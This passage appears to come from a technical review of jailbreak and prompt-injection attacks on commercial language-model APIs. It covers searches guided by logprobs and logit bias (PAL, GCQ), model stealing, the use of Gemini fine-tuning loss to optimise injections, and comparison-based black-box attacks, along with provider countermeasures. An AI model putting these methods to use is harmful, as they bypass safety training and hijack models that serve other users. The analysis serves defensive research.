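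A method can do well at one of these tasks and fail almost completely at the other. AutoDAN, a jailbreak method, evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and its original evaluation judged success by checking replies for stock refusal phrases. Hayase and colleagues tested it on the exact-string task with Vicuna-7B. One version produced one of the 574 strings and the other produced none, although AutoDAN used suffixes of about 70 tokens and minimised the same loss as GCQ. Its default settings allowed about as many queries as 128 rounds of GCQ, roughly a quarter of what GCQ had on the same model, but that difference can't explain a score of practically zero.

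TAP obtained harmful answers for 80% of requests on GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613. Hayase and colleagues described attacks like TAP as weaker than theirs, partly because such attacks don't make a model output exact harmful strings. That criticism is fair for exact strings, but it doesn't show that TAP is weaker at obtaining harmful answers.

PAL's verbatim rates, between 12% and 28%, are not directly comparable with GCQ's, although both count exact matches. PAL's target strings were polite openings, and its prompts always contained a harmful request that a chat model had been trained to refuse. GCQ could change the entire prompt, started from copies of the target string, and attacked a completion model, which tends to continue whatever text it is given. Ranking the attacks would require testing both on the same model with the same targets and budget, which neither group did.

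## How providers changed their APIs, and what later attacks show

OpenAI changed the API features behind PAL and GCQ twice, about five months before the papers appeared and about two weeks after. The later change made this kind of search much more expensive, but OpenAI seems to have made it for another reason. In 2025, two research groups showed that attackers could guide a search with other signals, including a model's ordinary text replies.

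### Two changes at OpenAI

According to Hayase and colleagues, OpenAI stopped returning logprobs for customer-supplied text around September 2023, so an attacker could no longer score a whole target string with one query. But OpenAI still offered other logprobs, and on 15 December 2023 it added them to the Chat Completions API, which serves its chat models, according to its *Changelog* (2026). PAL's tests on GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore relied on a feature that was two months old when the paper came out.

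That same month, Carlini and colleagues privately warned OpenAI, Google and other providers that a customer could combine logprobs with logit bias to steal part of a model. They had thought of the attack in 2020, realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs, and had a working version by November. After the standard 90-day disclosure period, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

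The attack exploits the last step of a language model's computation, which multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a large matrix to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Because h is much smaller than the vocabulary, the possible lists of logits fill only an h-dimensional subspace. An attacker who collects the full logits for more than h random prompts can stack them into a table and count its linearly independent rows, which gives h. With more work, the attacker can also recover the matrix itself from the same data, up to a linear transformation.

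Carlini and colleagues extracted this matrix from two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, and found that h was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also recovered the value of h for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed, and estimated that extracting that model's whole matrix would cost less than $2,000.

The March change was more likely a response to the disclosure, whose 90-day period began in December, than to PAL and GCQ, although its timing suggests a link to them. Carlini and colleagues present the changes at both companies as fixes for model stealing and don't mention either jailbreak paper. OpenAI's changelog has no entry for the change, and its two entries for March 2024 concern an unrelated product, the Assistants API.

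Four of GCQ's five authors (Hayase, Carlini, Tramèr and Nasr) also co-wrote the model-stealing paper, which has 13 authors.

### What the March change stopped

OpenAI kept both logit bias and logprobs, but logit bias now affects only which token the model outputs, not the logprobs the API returns. As a result, neither of the quick methods for recovering a hidden probability works anymore.

After the change, the API can still return a target token's logprob if the token is on its list of the model's most likely choices. That list has grown since PAL and GCQ appeared, from the top five tokens in early 2024 to the top 20 by the time of *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025). A longer list helps most near the end of a successful search, when the target tokens have become fairly likely. At the start, they may still be missing from the list.

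Hayase and colleagues noted that a slower method could still recover hidden scores in May 2024, but that it would make the attack "significantly more expensive". GCQ had cost an average of 14 cents a string, so a twentyfold increase would have brought it to only $2.80. That increase would matter to someone who wanted thousands of strings, but probably not to someone who wanted one.

The change also made the API less useful to honest customers. A developer using a model to answer multiple-choice questions could previously add the same bias to each answer's letter so that the API returned scores for all of them. Since March 2024, the API may not return a score for an unlikely answer.

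### Which scores remain in late 2026

OpenAI has since removed logprobs from its most capable models, at least when they reason (work through a problem in intermediate text before answering). In its October 2026 guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to stop requesting logprobs unless they turn reasoning off. Developers can turn it off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they return no logprobs. When OpenAI announced that Astra lacks logprobs and a custom temperature setting, it presented this as a point for developers to consider when switching models and gave no security reason.

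Logit bias has not disappeared either. In November 2026, OpenAI's reference page for its chat API, *Create chat completion*, still listed both logit bias and logprobs, with a warning that support varies by model. OpenAI still publishes instructions for using logit bias on "supported" models. Reasoning models probably aren't among them, since Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, listed both features as unsupported on reasoning models in 2025.

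OpenAI is phasing out its older chat models, which answer without reasoning. It plans to shut down the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

Anthropic had less to change because it never offered logit bias, as Carlini and colleagues pointed out. Its API still returned only text in 2025, when Zhang, Ding and colleagues published *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*. Google restricted the combination of features in 2024 but later added logprobs to Gemini.

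The 2024 experiments on OpenAI's services are now hard to repeat. OpenAI gives September 2024 as the shutdown date for the older GPT-3.5-Turbo version that PAL attacked. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed a shutdown date of 28 September 2026 for the newer version and for GCQ's target, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and 27 October 2025 for the content filter that GCQ evaded. By mid-November 2026, the two GPT-3.5 models were no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that OpenAI shut them down on schedule. Anyone with a copy of the open-weight models, Llama-2 and Vicuna, can still run them.

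### Getting the loss from a fine-tuning service

Removing scores from one part of an API doesn't help if another part returns something equivalent. Labunets and colleagues found that Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini models reported the loss on customers' training examples, so that customers could monitor the training. This loss is essentially the number that PAL and GCQ had to reconstruct.

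Training normally changes the model, so each measurement would apply to a slightly different model. The researchers set the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) so low that the model barely changed. The service also shuffled the examples before reporting their losses, so the researchers had to work out the order. Their method misplaced 7–8% of the examples, but the search still worked.

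They used the losses for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will process for someone else, such as a web page or an email. They kept a hand-written instruction fixed and searched for the best 20 tokens to put on each side of it. They tested the attack on 40 examples from Purple Llama, a set of security tests published by Meta, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the model had followed the hidden instruction.

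| Version of the attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Search guided by random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Search guided by the reported loss | About 65% | 82% |

The random-number version changed only the loss, so the loss contributed about 20 percentage points of the improvement on each model, and the rest came from elsewhere. Both versions tried many prompts and reported the best result for each example, which raises the success rate even without useful feedback. The researchers also added a short hand-written phrase to the starting text of 15 examples, but not to the original instructions used as the baseline.

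All the attack's runs together cost less than $10, because Google did not charge for fine-tuning at the time, but one example took about 16 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each example took 90 fine-tuning jobs. Labunets and colleagues compared these 90 queries with the 15 million in a test by Google, which had achieved success rates of only 0–9% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. This comparison overstates the gap, because each job scored 1,000 candidates, so an example needed about 90,000 measurements. Google had also been looking for single strings that worked across many cases, which is harder than tailoring one to each.

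The researchers told Google about the problem in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google stopped customers from choosing very small learning rates and required them to process at least four examples at a time, so a reported loss no longer belonged to one input. These changes removed the two conditions the published attack depended on. They also restricted developers who had good reasons to adjust these settings, such as fine-tuning on a small dataset. All the success rates above predate these changes.

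OpenAI is closing its own self-serve fine-tuning service. It barred new customers in May 2026 and, from 6 January 2027, will stop existing customers from starting jobs. OpenAI didn't mention security in the announcement, and Labunets and colleagues tested only Google's service, so the closure is not evidence of a similar leak at OpenAI.

### Guiding a search with text alone

Zhang and colleagues' attack works without any reported score. It prompts the target model to compare two versions of an input and choose the one closer to the attacker's goal. If the model chooses the new version, the search continues from there. Otherwise, the search keeps the old version and tries another random change. For text, this resembles the random search in GCQ, with the model's choice replacing a measured loss. The attack needs no proxy model.

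The comparison is essential because the models were poor at rating a single input. When the researchers asked the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-72B to rate its confidence about an image from 1 to 100, nearly all its answers were 0, 5 or 95. Such ratings are too coarse to show whether a small change helped. Models also often refused to rate a jailbreak prompt, but they usually treated a comparison as harmless.

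The researchers could check Qwen's comparisons against its real logits. The comparisons sometimes ranked a worse input above a better one, but only when the two were close. More often they missed an improvement, which slowed the search but didn't move it to a worse input.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on images, prompt injections and jailbreaks, and reported that it was highly effective on all three, averaging between 5 and 450 queries. PAL's successful runs on GPT-3.5-Turbo had averaged well over a thousand. These averages come from different models and tasks. In the jailbreak tests, language models judged whether the replies to the 50 requests were harmful, whereas people had judged PAL's. Still, an attack without access to scores doesn't necessarily need more queries.

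The image tests show most clearly what the comparisons add, because every model answered correctly on all 57 images before the attack. With jailbreaks and prompt injections, some prompts work before any search, as the Gemini results show. In the tests below, the attack was meant to make a model deny that an object in the image was there, using changes too small for a person to notice.

| Target model | Comparisons alone | Transfer attack alone | Transfer attack, then comparisons |
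|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% |

The comparisons worked on every model, including Anthropic's, which had never returned scores. But they were usually weaker than a transfer attack, and did better on only one of the ten models tested, Claude Haiku 3.5. They were most useful as a second stage, where they added 19 successes out of 57 on Claude Opus 4 but only one on GPT-4o mini, where the transfer attack had already succeeded nearly every time.

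Zhang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable because they make better comparisons. The Qwen results fit this well, with success rising from 5.3% on the smallest model to 47.4% on the largest. But the commercial results don't fit, since Claude Haiku 3.5 was more vulnerable than the larger Claude Opus 4, and GPT-4o mini was more vulnerable than the newer GPT-5 mini. Safety training or image handling could explain these differences, but the claim is well supported only within one family of open-weight models.

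These results also provide little evidence about GCQ's exact-string task, because none of the three settings required a model to reproduce a long string token for token.

### Defences and their costs

Removing logprobs is the simplest defence, and it stops PAL and GCQ as published. It also forces attackers to use a weaker signal, because a choice between two inputs reveals at most one bit of information, while logprobs show how much better one input is. Zhang and colleagues' results show that this isn't a complete defence. Without logprobs, developers can't use them to decide, for example, when a model is unsure enough about a classification to send it to a person. Anthropic has never offered logprobs, and OpenAI now withholds them on its best models.

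A provider could instead filter improbable text. Suffixes from PAL and GCQ are mostly gibberish, so a language model gives their tokens very low probabilities, and the filter could block any request whose average logprob falls below a threshold. This would do nothing against TAP, which writes ordinary prose. It could also miss short strings in long documents, since the 40 unusual tokens added by the Gemini attack would barely change the average for a ten-page report. Checking the text in short stretches would catch more of these strings, but it would also flag more part numbers, program code, misspellings and text in languages that the filter's model knows poorly.

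Making transfer harder would matter most where transfer works best, as with GPT-4o mini. The image attack on that model would have lost almost half its successes if the attacker could only have used comparisons. A provider might try to make transfer harder by preventing others from training models on its outputs, as Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's. But that would restrict legitimate research and competing products, and it can't affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded. It also wouldn't stop attacks that need no proxy, including RAL and Zhang and colleagues' method, and it probably wouldn't stop GCQ, which worked with an ordinary base model as its proxy.

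Detecting streams of similar queries looks more promising, because any search that makes small changes must send many nearly identical requests. PAL's thousands of queries per success would be conspicuous from a single account. An attack that needs only a few dozen would be much harder to spot, and an attacker could divide a longer one among several accounts. Many honest customers, such as a shop sorting its reviews with one fixed prompt, also send thousands of requests that differ by a few words. To tell attackers from these customers, a provider has to compare requests over time, so it must keep some record of them. OpenAI already asks developers to attach a stable identifier for each of their users to help it find people who break its rules, and recommends hashing names and email addresses first.

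Labunets and colleagues described their fine-tuning jobs as indistinguishable from legitimate ones, which seems too strong. A set of 1,000 training examples that differ only in a few meaningless tokens is unusual, and so is a learning rate too small to train anything. Scanning the examples for harmful content would be less reliable, as they pointed out, because an attacker can encode the content and a prompt injection may contain nothing that breaks a content policy.

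Providers can also check the model's answer, and this check doesn't depend on how the attacker found the prompt. While GPT-5.6 is writing, OpenAI runs classifiers that check for misuse in cybersecurity and biology. They can block an answer or pause it for several seconds. OpenAI warns that they sometimes interrupt legitimate work, particularly security research, because attack and defence can look alike at first.
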